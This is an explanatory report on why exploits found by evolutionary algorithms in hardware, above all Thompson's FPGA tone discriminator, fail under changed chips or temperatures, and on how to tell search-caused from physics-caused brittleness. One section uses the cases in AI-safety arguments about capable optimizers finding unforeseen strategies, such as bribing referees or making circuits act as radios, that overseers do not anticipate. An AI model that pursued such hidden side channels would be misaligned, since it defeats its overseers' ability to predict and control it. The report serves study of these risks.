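# Brittle Exploits Caused by Blind Search and by the Physics They Rely On

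## What are brittle exploits, and what could make them brittle?

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer procedure that generates many varied designs, scores each on a task, and breeds the next batch from the better ones. By the mid-1990s researchers were using these algorithms to design electronic circuits, robot controllers and simulated creatures. Some of the designs scored well through an effect that the researchers had neither intended nor modelled, such as a stray electrical influence between neighbouring parts of a chip. Scoring well in this way is an exploit. A coupling is the causal link behind the exploit, through which one part of a system or its surroundings influences another.

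Many of these exploits are brittle, meaning that they lose much of their performance after a modest change in the evaluation conditions (the chip, temperature, surroundings or simulator settings under which the candidates were scored). The best-known case is a circuit that Thompson described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, which told two tones apart perfectly on the bench. It developed faults when he warmed or cooled the chip beyond the range of about 10°C used during evolution, and it lost about 7% of its score when he moved it to another region of the same chip.

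The brittleness could come from the search that produced the circuit or from the electrical coupling the circuit relies on. The search algorithm scored every candidate on one patch of one chip, so nothing favoured a design that would also work elsewhere, and a sturdier design using the same physics may have existed. Alternatively, any circuit that relies on stray electrical effects may be brittle, because those effects differ from chip to chip and drift with heat. The cause matters for predicting what an informed optimizer could do, meaning a person or system that chooses designs using a model of the mechanism. If the search caused the brittleness, an informed optimizer should often be able to make the same effect work reliably. Understanding the coupling would mostly be a reason to avoid it if the coupling itself was the cause.

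### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Biological evolution needs replication, variation and selection, none of which depends on DNA. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, describes the usual way of reproducing them in software. The program copies a data structure that serves as a genome and makes random changes to the copy. Selection uses a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before falling over. The researcher wants a good walk, but only the distance affects which robots have offspring.

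In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) describe a small experiment that shows the steps. They wanted to connect 100 simulated logic gates, each with a delay of a few billionths of a second, so that one gate's output would switch on and off a thousand times a second. They gave the program no clock and no slow components. Each genome was a string of bits, with one segment per gate that set which logical function the gate computed and where its two inputs came from. The program started with 30 random strings and then repeated the following cycle.

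1. **Scoring.** The program simulated each network for up to 10 milliseconds and noted the times t₁, t₂, … at which the output changed. A perfect output would change every 0.5 milliseconds, so the error was the average of |(tₙ − tₙ₋₁) − 0.5 ms|, and the fitness was 1 divided by that error.
2. **Selection.** The program discarded the five worst networks and ranked the other 25. The top-ranked network was 20 times as likely to become a parent as the bottom one, and the best network also passed unchanged into the next generation.
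3. **Variation.** Most offspring combined the first part of one parent's string with the remainder of another's. The program then flipped bits at random, between one and two per string on average.

The best network in the random starting population oscillated at about 18 MHz. After 40 generations, the best oscillated at about 4 kHz, some 4,500 times slower. Fitness was still rising when the researchers stopped the run because the simulation took too much processor time. They had to probe the internal gates to learn how the network produced such a low frequency. Trains of pulses with slightly different frequencies were drifting in and out of step, which produces a much slower rhythm known as a beat.

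The program held strings and scores and kept the strings that scored well, but nothing in it represented beating. The search is blind in the sense that it varies candidates and keeps the best scorers with no model of why they score well. It can still be very effective, as this run shows, but it cannot distinguish a design that works for a dependable reason from one that works because of some accident of the test.

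### FPGAs and the digital abstraction

Evolving a physical circuit this way requires hardware that a computer can rewire thousands of times. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is such a chip. Configuration bits in its on-chip memory determine its circuit, so writing new bits changes the circuit. The model in Thompson's experiment had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each linked to its four neighbours and able to compute any logical function of two inputs. He used a 10 × 10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to specify, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁵⁴², possible configurations. Those 1,800 bits could serve directly as the genome. No setting of the bits could damage this chip, which helped because an algorithm that writes random strings would eventually write a harmful one if any existed.

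The manufacturer sells an FPGA as an array of logic gates, which take in and give out zeros and ones. Physically, each gate is a small group of transistors, whose voltages vary continuously. The group has high gain, so a small change at the input pushes the output nearly all the way to one extreme or the other. In ordinary use the output therefore sits close to 0 volts or 5 volts. Designers treat these as 0 and 1 and ignore the voltages in between, a simplification called the digital abstraction.

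The logical description of a circuit holds only because designers work to keep it true. A gate takes a moment to switch, and during that moment its output is neither 0 nor 1. If another part of the circuit responds to this intermediate value, the logical description no longer predicts what the circuit will do. Thompson and colleagues describe the usual precautions. Designers split the circuit into modules that are shielded from one another's switching, and they often add a global clock so that each part acts on its inputs only at a tick, after the voltages have settled. They normally avoid loops of gates that feed back into each other without such control.

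Designers need these rules because working out a circuit on paper without them would be hopeless. Thompson points out that a designer who wanted to use the full physics would need coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in the circuit, and would have to consider them at every stage. The rules also keep small variations in the physics from changing the output. When the output depends only on settled zeros and ones, a chip whose gates run slightly slow gives the same answers as any other, provided the clock leaves enough time. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe the conventional constraints as a means to "robust and predictable operation".

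### Search on real hardware and search in a simulator

Hardware-tested evolution scores each candidate on a real device and can dispense with the usual design rules. If the score depends on the voltage at one output pin, for example, anything that moves that voltage the right way raises the score, even if it breaks those rules. Gates can hover between 0 and 1, and loops can run without a clock. Thompson and colleagues expected that evolution on real chips would use time delays, parasitic capacitance (unwanted storage of charge between nearby conductors), cross-talk between wires and other properties that designers try to suppress.

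Effects from outside the chip are available too. Bird and Layzell report a circuit that was supposed to oscillate but instead amplified radio signals from nearby computers. Because the circuit ran on real hardware, radio reception was available without anyone listing it as an option.

A simulator, by contrast, contains only the effects that somebody wrote into it. According to Bird and Layzell, this is because the programmer has to specify how each outside influence changes the state of a simulated sensor, and has to leave out whatever looks irrelevant to keep the computation manageable. A simulated circuit can't pick up radio waves unless the simulator includes them. Delays were the only analogue property available to the 100-gate oscillator, so its exploit had to rely on timing. Simulating a chip's physics in full detail often takes too much computation to be practical, which was one of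 the arguments Thompson and colleagues gave for using real chips.

However, simulators include their programmers' mistakes. Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which an evolutionary search magnified a small flaw in the simulated physics. In one, virtual swimmers gained speed by quickly twitching small body parts, which took advantage of errors that built up when the program calculated fast motion in separate time steps. These are model-only exploits, since the effect exists in the program but not in the system it represents. An exploit of cross-talk on a real chip relies on an effect that a second chip also has, although the exploit may still work poorly there.

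### The inference from brittleness

People have used these experiments in arguments about advanced AI. *real is rich*, a page on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on AI alignment), argues that almost every real-world problem has far more possible solutions than it appears to, because most real things are connected to many others. For example, a chess player who wants to win can make good moves, but can also bribe the referees, drug the opponent, or force badly designed circuits to act as a radio and reach a nearby wireless network. *rich domain*, a set of draft notes on the same site, mentions the evolved radio while warning against assuming that an agent smarter than its overseers has only a narrow range of strategies.

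The laboratory record suggests an objection to this use of the evidence:

1. The known exploits of physical side effects are fragile. A change of temperature, chip or surroundings degrades them.
2. A fragile exploit is unreliable for anyone who cannot hold the evaluation conditions fixed, and outside a laboratory hardly anyone can.
3. So exploits of this type are unreliable in practice.
4. So a capable optimizer would gain little from them.

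The first step has decent support, including the tone circuit. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) found that the frequencies of oscillators evolved on FPGAs shifted with temperature and with the particular piece of silicon, and described these sensitivities as having "negative implications". Bird and Layzell concede that their circuits "do not always generalise well".

People who raise this objection still accept that the couplings exist, that they are numerous and that people fail to foresee them. They deny only that having many strange routes to a goal means having many usable ones. A capable optimizer usually has ordinary methods that work every time, so it has less reason to use a trick that works only on one chip in cool conditions. If greater capability means better judgement about what will work, a more capable optimizer might use such tricks less than a blind search does.

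The argument is weakest where it moves from its first step, which covers the exploits researchers have recorded, to its third, which covers exploits of side effects in general. The recorded circuits came from blind search, mostly under a single set of conditions, so they may be a poor sample of what the same couplings allow.

### The reply: the search made them fragile

According to the reply, the record shows what happens when nobody asks for robustness. A fitness function cannot separate two designs that score equally well, even if only one would survive a warm day, so the search may well keep the one that would fail. Thompson took roughly this view of his own circuit. It worked over the whole range of temperatures that the population had experienced, and he thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it". Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms in stable habitats,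 where narrow specialists do well. They argue that general solutions appear only where conditions vary a lot.

One proposed remedy is to vary the conditions during scoring. Thompson and colleagues suggested changing the temperature or power supply between trials, testing each candidate on several nominally identical chips, or shifting and rotating the circuit on a single chip. Thompson planned a version with about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and run at a range of supply voltages. He expected this to help but said success was "not certain", because no test could cover every combination of conditions.

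At first sight, the simulated oscillator clearly supports the reply. The program drew each gate's delay at random, between 1 and 5 nanoseconds, and held the delays fixed throughout the search. When Thompson and colleagues drew new delays for the finished network, it performed no better than a randomly generated one. The simulation had no heat, ageing or outside interference, so only the new delays could explain the collapse.

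But the mechanism also gives some reason to think that the physics itself caused the brittleness. The frequency of a beat is the difference between two frequencies, f₁ − f₂, and a small difference between large quantities is very sensitive to both of them. If two pulse trains near 18 MHz had to produce a 4 kHz beat directly, a shift of about 0.02% in either one would be as large as the beat itself. The evolved network spread its beating across many gates, so the figure is only an illustration, but it suggests why a slow rhythm made from fast, unregulated delays might be delicate however it was found. The experiment did not include a search for an arrangement of the same gates that would tolerate new delays, so we can't tell from the collapse alone which explanation is right.

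Thompson and colleagues, who proposed varied testing, wrote that exploiting a physical property has to be traded against sensitivity to variation in it. For example, a design that must work on every chip cannot depend on a value peculiar to one of them. Thompson attributed his circuit's trouble with temperature both to the limits of its testing and to a physical cause. The circuit could keep time only by the natural behaviour of its components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all change with temperature. Still, Thompson and colleagues expected that a circuit forced to tolerate some variation could use much more of the physics than a conventional design does.

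The field's later history doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, a trade-press piece written about 25 years after the tone circuit, reported no mainstream application of evolvable hardware that its author knew of. That would make equal sense if the couplings were too hard to control for use in engineering or if conventional chips were good enough that few companies saw a reason to try.

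Another argument for the reply is that an informed optimizer can predict and correct for some failures without more testing. Somebody who knows that a circuit keeps time by charging a stray capacitance can work out, before warming the chip, that heat will change the timing. They can then add a second element that drifts the opposite way, or measure the temperature and correct for it. Such corrections are possible when the drift follows temperature in a regular way. But if the coupling varies with things the optimizer can neither measure nor control, or if its signal is too weak to stand out from noise, knowing the mechanism may not be enough to produce a working design.

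## How can brittleness from the search be told apart from brittleness in the coupling?

Anyone with a finished exploit can measure how much worse it performs away from the bench. To find the cause, they also need to know how well the best design using the same coupling would perform across the same conditions. Robust optimization provides standard tools for such comparisons. Beyer and Sendhoff (2007), in *Robust optimization*, describe the field as the search for designs that are immune to production tolerances, drift during operation and sensitivities in the model.

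### Scoring a design across conditions

Ordinary optimization treats the surroundings as constant and gives each design one score. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, makes the surroundings a second input. Here, f(x, c) is the score of design x under condition c. For Thompson's tone circuit, x is the string of 1,800 configuration bits, and c covers the temperature, the region of the chip used and anything else outside the design that affects the output.

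To compare two designs, an engineer needs a number for each that doesn't depend on c. Two common choices are the average and the worst value of f(x, c) over the conditions the design will meet. An average can hide large swings because good and bad deviations cancel, according to Jin and Branke's *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (2005). Worst-case methods are often too pessimistic, according to *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025), since they can give up a lot of ordinary performance to prepare for an unlikely extreme. The calculations below use the average, which Jin and Branke found to be the usual target in work on evolutionary algorithms.

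Noise in the scoring gives the same design a different score each time, and averaging n independent readings shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n. But averaging doesn't show how the design would perform if a condition that stayed fixed throughout the search were to change. A thousand readings of the tone circuit on one patch of one chip would give a very precise score for that patch but no information about any other.

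### Splitting the loss

Let c₀ be the evaluation conditions and x* the design that the search found. The loss is the found design's score under c₀ minus its average over the conditions of use:

Loss = f(x*, c₀) − average of f(x*, c)

Now let M be the best average that any design using the same coupling achieves. Adding and subtracting M divides the loss into two parts:

- Coupling-caused part = f(x*, c₀) − M
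- Search-caused part = M − average of f(x*, c)

This split was devised for this report and is not a standard result. Its second part closely resembles regret. *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty* (Inatsu, 2025) defines regret as the best achievable robust score minus the robust score of the design that the algorithm chose. Here, the best score is taken only over designs that use the same coupling.

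Suppose a circuit will spend equal time at three temperatures, but the search scored candidates only at the middle one. Designs A and B use the same coupling, and no design that uses it has a better average score across the three temperatures than B.

| | Cool | Middle | Warm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Design B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The search picks A because 1.00 beats 0.90 at the only temperature it tried. A's loss is 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40. The coupling accounts for 1.00 − 0.87, or about 0.13, and the search for 0.87 − 0.60, or about 0.27. So two thirds of the loss was avoidable without giving up the coupling.

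Only 0.03 of the 0.13 is the drop from B's score at the middle temperature to its average. The other 0.10 is how far B scores below A at the middle temperature. The coupling-caused part therefore includes the score lost in exchange for robustness as well as any brittleness that remains. Jin and Branke note that a robust optimum need not be an optimum of the original score, and that there is usually a trade-off between robustness and that score.

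### A case where both designs are known

Real cases rarely come with a design B, but *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) provides one for a simulated antenna. The antenna has 40 concentric rings, and the designer chooses a weight for each ring's signal. The combined response should lie between 0.9 and 1 for directions 77° to 90° above the plane of the rings, and should be as small as possible between 0° and 70°. The response is a weighted sum of known functions, so linear programming, a standard method, finds the best weights directly.

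With perfect components, the best design has a stray response of at most 0.018. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then added random errors of up to 0.1% to the weights to mimic imperfect components. In 100 random trials the peak stray response ranged from 97 to 536, which makes the antenna useless. They also computed weights for the same 40 rings to tolerate such errors. This robust design has a stray response of 0.065 with perfect components and stayed below 0.066 in the trials. Even with errors of 2%, twenty times what the design was built for, the stray response never exceeded 0.072.

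Lower scores are better here, so the signs in the split reverse. The first design's loss is at least 97. The robust design shows that the same rings can average below 0.066 under the smaller errors, so the coupling caused less than 0.05 of that loss, and optimizing for one exact set of weights caused nearly all of it.

The first design failed because it relied on large contributions from the rings cancelling almost exactly. An error of 0.1% in each weight can change the total by at most a thousandth of the summed sizes of those contributions. For such errors to produce a stray response of 536, the sizes must add up to more than 500,000 in some direction, yet without the errors the contributions cancel to within 0.018. The 100-gate oscillator raised a similar worry, because a slow beat is a small difference between fast rhythms. The delicate cancellation was avoidable in the antenna, so finding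 one in a brittle design isn't enough to show that the coupling caused the brittleness.

Small errors can ruin optimal solutions in other problems too. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski took 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programming problems, and randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90, the original optimal solution then broke at least one constraint by more than half of that constraint's limit. Yet their paper *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000) reports that robust solutions to these problems "nearly lose nothing in optimality".

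This is not a reliable forecast for evolved circuits, because in all of these problems the equations were known and the errors were small changes to listed numbers with known limits. Stray influences on a chip may vary much more, and in ways that nobody has listed. The antenna still shows that the search can cause almost all of a catastrophic loss.

### What the split depends on

The largest practical difficulty is that M is rarely known. Any design that uses the same coupling and has a better average than the found one sets a lower bound on the loss caused by the search and an upper bound on the loss caused by the coupling. Any conclusion that the coupling is responsible may therefore need revision if a better design is found. In the temperature example, if someone later found a design C that averaged 0.95, the part of A's loss attributed to the coupling would fall from 0.13 to 0.05.

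The result also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the circuit will spend 90% of its time at the middle temperature and 5% at each of the other two. A then averages 0.94 and B about 0.90. If no other design does better, A is the best available, and its remaining loss of 0.06 comes entirely from the coupling, not the search.

The split also depends on which resources a design may use. The main ones are calibration (measuring each device and adjusting for it), feedback (correcting the output during operation) and redundancy (combining several copies). If the rules allow a heater and a thermostat that hold the chip at the middle temperature, A scores 1.00 at any outside temperature. M rises to 1.00, and the whole loss of 0.40 counts as search-caused, although neither the circuit nor its physics has changed. It would be odd to blame the search algorithm for this loss if it could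 only set configuration bits. The allowed resources have to be stated before the split means much, and they should match the question. A prediction of what an informed optimizer could do should allow the resources that this optimizer would have.

Engineers face the same issue when they classify uncertainty. Lelièvre, Beaurepaire and colleagues (2016), in *On the Consideration of Uncertainty in Design*, distinguish between uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, which more effort could reduce, and inherent randomness, which more data cannot reduce. They quote Beyer and Sendhoff's remark that designers have to "live with" inherent randomness. Kruisselbrink argues that in practice the person who models the problem decides which type an uncertainty is. For example, a manufacturer that sends one configuration to every customer has to treat differences between chips as random, but one that measures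 each chip before configuring it can treat them as known.

The coupling-caused part can be negative if the evaluation conditions were unusually hard. Suppose a design scores 0.7 on an electrically noisy bench and averages 0.6 in use, while the best design with the same coupling averages 0.8. The loss of 0.1 divides into −0.1 from the coupling, which reflects only the harshness of the bench, and 0.2 from the search. The search-caused part can't be negative, because M is the best average among designs that include the one found.

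### Tests that estimate the split

The most direct test is to repeat the search with the varied scoring that Thompson and colleagues proposed, selecting on the average. Some conditions are easier to vary than others: a heated chamber can set the temperature, but a laboratory has to take chips as the factory made them. Jin and Branke describe ways to limit the cost, such as applying the same sample of disturbances to every candidate in a generation, or reusing the scores of similar candidates from earlier in the run. The winner then needs a trial under conditions that played no part in its selection, since it may simply have adapted to the whole sample. If it still does better than the original, and still uses the coupling, the difference is search-caused. Failure says less, because the second search may have been too short. (How evolved circuits fared under varied testing is the subject of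 a later section.)

An engineer who understands the mechanism can also try to rebuild the effect deliberately, which can reach designs that the original algorithm had little chance of finding. A success again gives a minimum for M, but a failure may only mean that the engineer misunderstood the mechanism or lacked a good idea.

Both of these tests show what is possible, but an experimenter can learn what is impossible by measuring the coupling without any search. This means sending a known signal into one part of the system and recording how another part responds. Repeating the measurement across chips, temperatures and days shows how much the response varies and how clearly it stands out from background noise.

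Such measurements can put a ceiling on M. Suppose a circuit must tell two equally common signals apart through a coupling, and the signals produce voltages that differ by exactly one standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, a circuit that takes a single reading can be right at most about 69% of the time, whatever its design. Averaging 16 independent readings raises the limit to about 98%, so the ceiling depends on how much time the task allows. It also applies only to designs that use the coupling as the experimenter measured it. A ceiling from measurement and a minimum from a working design together confine M to a range, and a narrower range makes the split more certain.

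This works only if the new design still uses the old coupling. When a coupling is unreliable, varied testing favours designs that avoid it, so a robust new circuit may work through ordinary logic instead. To check, the experimenter can block the coupling, for example by shielding the circuit from radio waves or holding a neighbouring part at a fixed voltage, and score the circuit again. A large drop in score suggests that the circuit needs the coupling, though the intervention may have disturbed something else. Repeating the intervention on a circuit known not to use the coupling would help rule that out.

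If B worked equally well with the coupling blocked, it would no longer count as evidence about M. A would then be the only known design that uses the coupling, so M could be as low as 0.60, and the coupling might be responsible for the entire loss of 0.40.

### Two meanings of "blind search"

The phrase "blind search" can conflate two facts about the early experiments, that the algorithms had no model of why a design worked and that they scored designs under few conditions. Either can be true without the other. An algorithm without a model can test designs on many chips, and an engineer with an excellent model can use it with only one set of values. The antenna's first design was an example of the latter, since the equations for its response were complete but the optimization used them only with perfect weights.

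| | Few conditions considered | Many conditions considered |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search | Keeps whatever scores best on the bench, as with the tone circuit and the 100-gate oscillator | Keeps whatever scores best across a sample, as in Thompson's plan for about ten chips |
| Informed optimizer | Uses a model with one set of values, as in the first antenna design | Uses a model over a range of values, as in the robust antenna design |

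A designer can account for the conditions in the right-hand column through physical trials or calculation. The equations for the robust antenna design included a safety margin that covered a continuous range of errors, so nobody had to build many antennas to test them. A blind search can test only a sample of conditions, and Thompson doubted his ten-chip plan because of the gaps this leaves.

However, the calculation is only as accurate as the model. Jin and Branke point out that the error in an approximate scoring model is systematic, so rerunning the model repeats it. If every trial in a simulator contains the same fault, more trials will not expose an exploit that works only in the simulator. The conditions considered must then include the real system.

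The table separates causes of brittleness that can't be told apart by studying a single brittle circuit. If blind search over many conditions finds a sturdy design that uses the same coupling, then narrow testing caused much of the original brittleness, and fixing it didn't require understanding the mechanism. If the same search keeps failing but an engineer with a model succeeds, then understanding supplied something that wider sampling did not. Repeated failures of both would point to the coupling, especially if direct measurements also showed a low limit on what any design could achieve.

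## Why did the evolved tone discriminator depend on its chip and temperature?

Thompson's tone circuit is a good case for these tests because researchers moved it, heated it, disabled parts of it, simulated it and rebuilt it from other components. They didn't design these trials to measure how much of the loss came from the search and how much from the coupling, and some of the numbers needed for that are missing. But the trials suggest that the circuit depended on its place on the chip for one reason and on temperature largely for another.

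### How Thompson evolved the circuit

Thompson gave the circuit one input and one output. The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, at about 1 kHz or 10 kHz. He wanted the output to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock to time the wave against and no resistor and capacitor to filter it, either of which would have made the task easy. Each of its 100 cells passes on a signal within about 5 nanoseconds, but even the faster tone repeats only every 0.1 milliseconds, some 20,000 times longer. Thompson reports that many people thought the task impossible.

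The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. For each string, a desktop computer reset the chip, wrote in the new configuration and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in a shuffled order. An integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, gave one reading per burst. If S₁ is the sum of the five readings for the low tone and S₁₀ the sum for the high tone, the score was:

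fitness = |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10

A circuit scored well if its average output voltage differed a lot between the two tones, in either direction. The scoring constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but that difference was necessary. When the constants were equal, circuits that merely copied their input to their output scored slightly higher than they should have, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method also failed, because it recorded only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, so slight improvements did not raise the score.

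Selection and variation worked much as they did in the 100-gate run, with an average of 2.7 bits flipped per string. Each evaluation took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

No circuit in the first population responded to the tones. The best one held its output at 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and over the next thousand or so generations it produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. The output looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, after which there was no visible change.

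Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1) and scored the circuit again. If the score didn't drop, the program left the cell clamped. By repeating this, he found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Clamping the ones in the top-left corner had small effects, such as an occasional unwanted pulse. Clamping one at the bottom right caused severe damage, although nothing used the result it computed. Two live connections also ran through that cell. Thompson suggested that the unwired cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

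### What happened when the circuit moved

In popular retellings, the circuit often works on only one chip. *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, from Christ's College, Cambridge, says that the evolved program "wasn't effective" on another chip and that the method exploited the circuit's unique electromagnetic properties. Elektor's account was more careful, describing a loss of performance that further evolution could repair, but it also described hypothetical circuits that would work only in one place on one chip.

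When Thompson loaded the final population into a completely different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the circuit that had been the fittest lost about 7% of its score. The score is roughly proportional to the gap between the average output voltages for the two tones, so a gap of 5 volts would have shrunk to about 4.65. The circuit still told the tones apart, but its output was wrong a small part of the time.

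Another member of the same population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region. Thompson let evolution continue there, and it restored perfect performance after 100 generations, compared with about 4,100 for the original search. He then moved the new population back to the first region. Its best member again scored lower after the move, but another member performed perfectly.

The population had converged genetically before its scores began to rise, which helps explain these results. By then its members were variants of one design, so changing a small number of bits was apparently enough to adapt the design to a new site. But Thompson does not report repeating the clamping test after the move, so the relocated winner might have used somewhat different physics.

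Thompson later tried the original circuit on a second chip of the same model, which had not been used during evolution. Its performance degraded there too, but not to the total failure described in the popular story. Evolved circuits can fail completely on a new chip. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that an oscillator evolved on a modern FPGA gave no measurable output on two other chips, though it had a different task and used a different model of chip from Thompson's circuit.

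### How the circuit responds to the length of a pulse

By 1999, Thompson and Layzell, one of the two researchers who reported the evolved radio, had worked out most of what the tone circuit does, although popular accounts describe it as a complete mystery. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997) had introduced one of Thompson's circuits, which distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop", as a machine "that nobody understands".

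The researchers first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, all containing the unclocked feedback loops that designers normally avoid. When the input is high, a chain of gates in A and B stops the loops there. (For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, its output is 0 regardless of the other input.) Everything in A and B settles to a fixed value within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and stays fixed until the input drops. Part C is a short loop that includes the output, and it was also steady during this time.

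The output only changes just after the input falls, and it reaches its new value within 200 nanoseconds. A single high pulse is enough to set the output, which goes high after a short pulse and low after a long one. The length of the low stretches doesn't matter, as long as the input is low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after the pulse.

The input stays high for about 50 microseconds at a time in the high tone and about 500 microseconds in the low tone. During each pulse, the circuit goes still almost immediately, remains still for up to 25,000 times as long as it took to settle, and then responds according to how long it was still. Something in the circuit must therefore change in a way that depends on the pulse's length, even though no gate is switching.

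Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals one at a time to an outside pin. This sometimes stopped the circuit working, but they were able to observe at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit still worked, and they saw no activity during the pulse. Because very short spikes might be lost before reaching the pin, they also configured two cells as a spike detector, which found no spikes in any of the loops.

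They also tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulation, but failed even when they varied the delays and stray capacitances widely. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips (multiplexers are the electronic switches that make up the FPGA's gates) and imitated the relative delays, but that copy did not work either. Both copies had the same logic as the evolved circuit, so the behaviour seems to depend on how the FPGA implements it.

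A better clue came from an early ancestor, the first circuit in the run to respond to frequency at all. After each pulse it oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, so evolution had produced the timing effect by changing only details that should not have mattered, such as which neighbour a cell took an unused input from.

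Part A of the final circuit still behaves in a similar way. When the input falls, A starts to oscillate in one of two patterns, depending on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turn the difference during the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell successfully simulated this second stage. This stage depends on precise delays in the signals from A to B and C, and the unwired cells are all beside those signals' paths or part of them. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells on the chip, so the cells seem to fine-tune the delays.

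The first stage, in which the pulse length sets A's starting state, remains unexplained. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circuit activity, including beats like those the 100-gate oscillator used. They also ruled out metastability (a gate hovering between 0 and 1) and the slow warming of the chip by its own current. They guessed that a stray capacitance charges or discharges slowly during the pulse, but they could not identify it.

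The circuit thus relies on at least two physical effects that an ordinary logic design would leave out. One is the influence of the unwired cells on nearby delays, which popular accounts have mostly focused on. The other is the unidentified timing effect, without which the circuit would have no information about the tone.

The analysis also showed that small errors have little chance to build up over hours of use, because every high pulse returns the circuit to the same logic state.

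### What the temperature data imply

The circuit had evolved to distinguish a 1.042 kHz tone from a 10.416 kHz tone. Thompson tested it with input frequencies from about 0.6 to 31 kHz at three chip temperatures. He warmed the chip by placing a 60-watt bulb near it and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

| Chip temperature | Output | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5°C | Pulsed up to 5 V for a small part of the time on the 1.042 kHz tone | Output is steady at 0 V only below some frequency under 1.042 kHz |
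| 31.2°C | Steady 0 V below 1.6 kHz and steady 5 V above 4.5 kHz | The switching band runs from 1.6 to 4.5 kHz |
| 43.0°C | Pulsed down to 0 V for a small part of the time on the 10.416 kHz tone | Output is steady at 5 V only above some frequency over 10.416 kHz |

When it was hot or cold, the circuit still separated low frequencies from high ones, but the dividing line moved, and eventually one of the two tones fell inside the switching band. An ordinary digital circuit, by contrast, usually behaves the same until it gets close to its thermal limit, then fails suddenly.

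Thompson's figures also allow an estimate of how fast the line moved with temperature, though neither he nor Layzell made one. Warming the chip by 11.8 degrees raised the top of the band from 4.5 kHz to at least 10.416 kHz, a factor of at least 2.3, or at least 7.4% per degree, compounded. Cooling it by 7.7 degrees lowered the bottom of the band from 1.6 kHz to at most 1.042 kHz, a factor of at least 1.5, or at least 5.7% per degree.

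The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the population experienced, about 26 to 36°C, so the bottom of the band took at least 5 degrees of cooling to reach 1.042 kHz. It therefore moved by at most about 9% per degree. If the rate was constant, it was between 7.4% and 9% per degree, and the switching frequencies doubled with every 8 to 10 degrees of warming.

A constant percentage is an assumption, but it fits better than the most obvious alternative, a constant number of milliseconds per degree. Under that alternative, the band would have to move by at least 0.04 milliseconds per degree to explain the cold result. Over 11.8 degrees of warming, the same drift would have kept the output at 0 volts for nearly all of the high tone, but Thompson saw it drop only briefly.

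Changes in gate delay don't explain the size or the direction of the temperature effect. A silicon transistor that is switched on conducts less freely when warm, because its charge carriers become less mobile. In the usual textbook approximation, their mobility falls as T^−1.5, where T is the absolute temperature. This slows a gate by about 0.5% per degree near room temperature, though a fall in the transistor's switching voltage usually offsets some of the slowing. Over 11.8 degrees, the gates would slow by about 6%. If the circuit's timing followed its gates, warming would have lowered the switching frequencies slightly, but they more than doubled.

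Leakage current, the tiny current that flows through parts of a chip that are meant to be off, fits much better. One common type grows roughly as exp(−E/2kT), where E is the energy needed to free an electron in silicon, about 1.12 electronvolts, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Near 33°C, this formula gives an increase of about 7% per degree, and smaller temperature effects bring it closer to 8%. Another type grows as exp(−E/kT), or about 15% per degree, which would be too fast to fit the cold data.

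The direction is right as well. Suppose that a leak of current I slowly changes the voltage on a stray capacitance C. The time needed for a change of ΔV is:

t = C × ΔV / I

If warming doubles I, it halves t, so a pulse needs to be only half as long to count as long, and the switching frequencies double. At 43°C even the short pulses of the high tone would sometimes count as long, so the output would sometimes drop to 0 volts, as Thompson observed. At 23.5°C the leak would be slower and the long pulses of the low tone would sometimes count as short, which matches the pulses up to 5 volts seen at that temperature.

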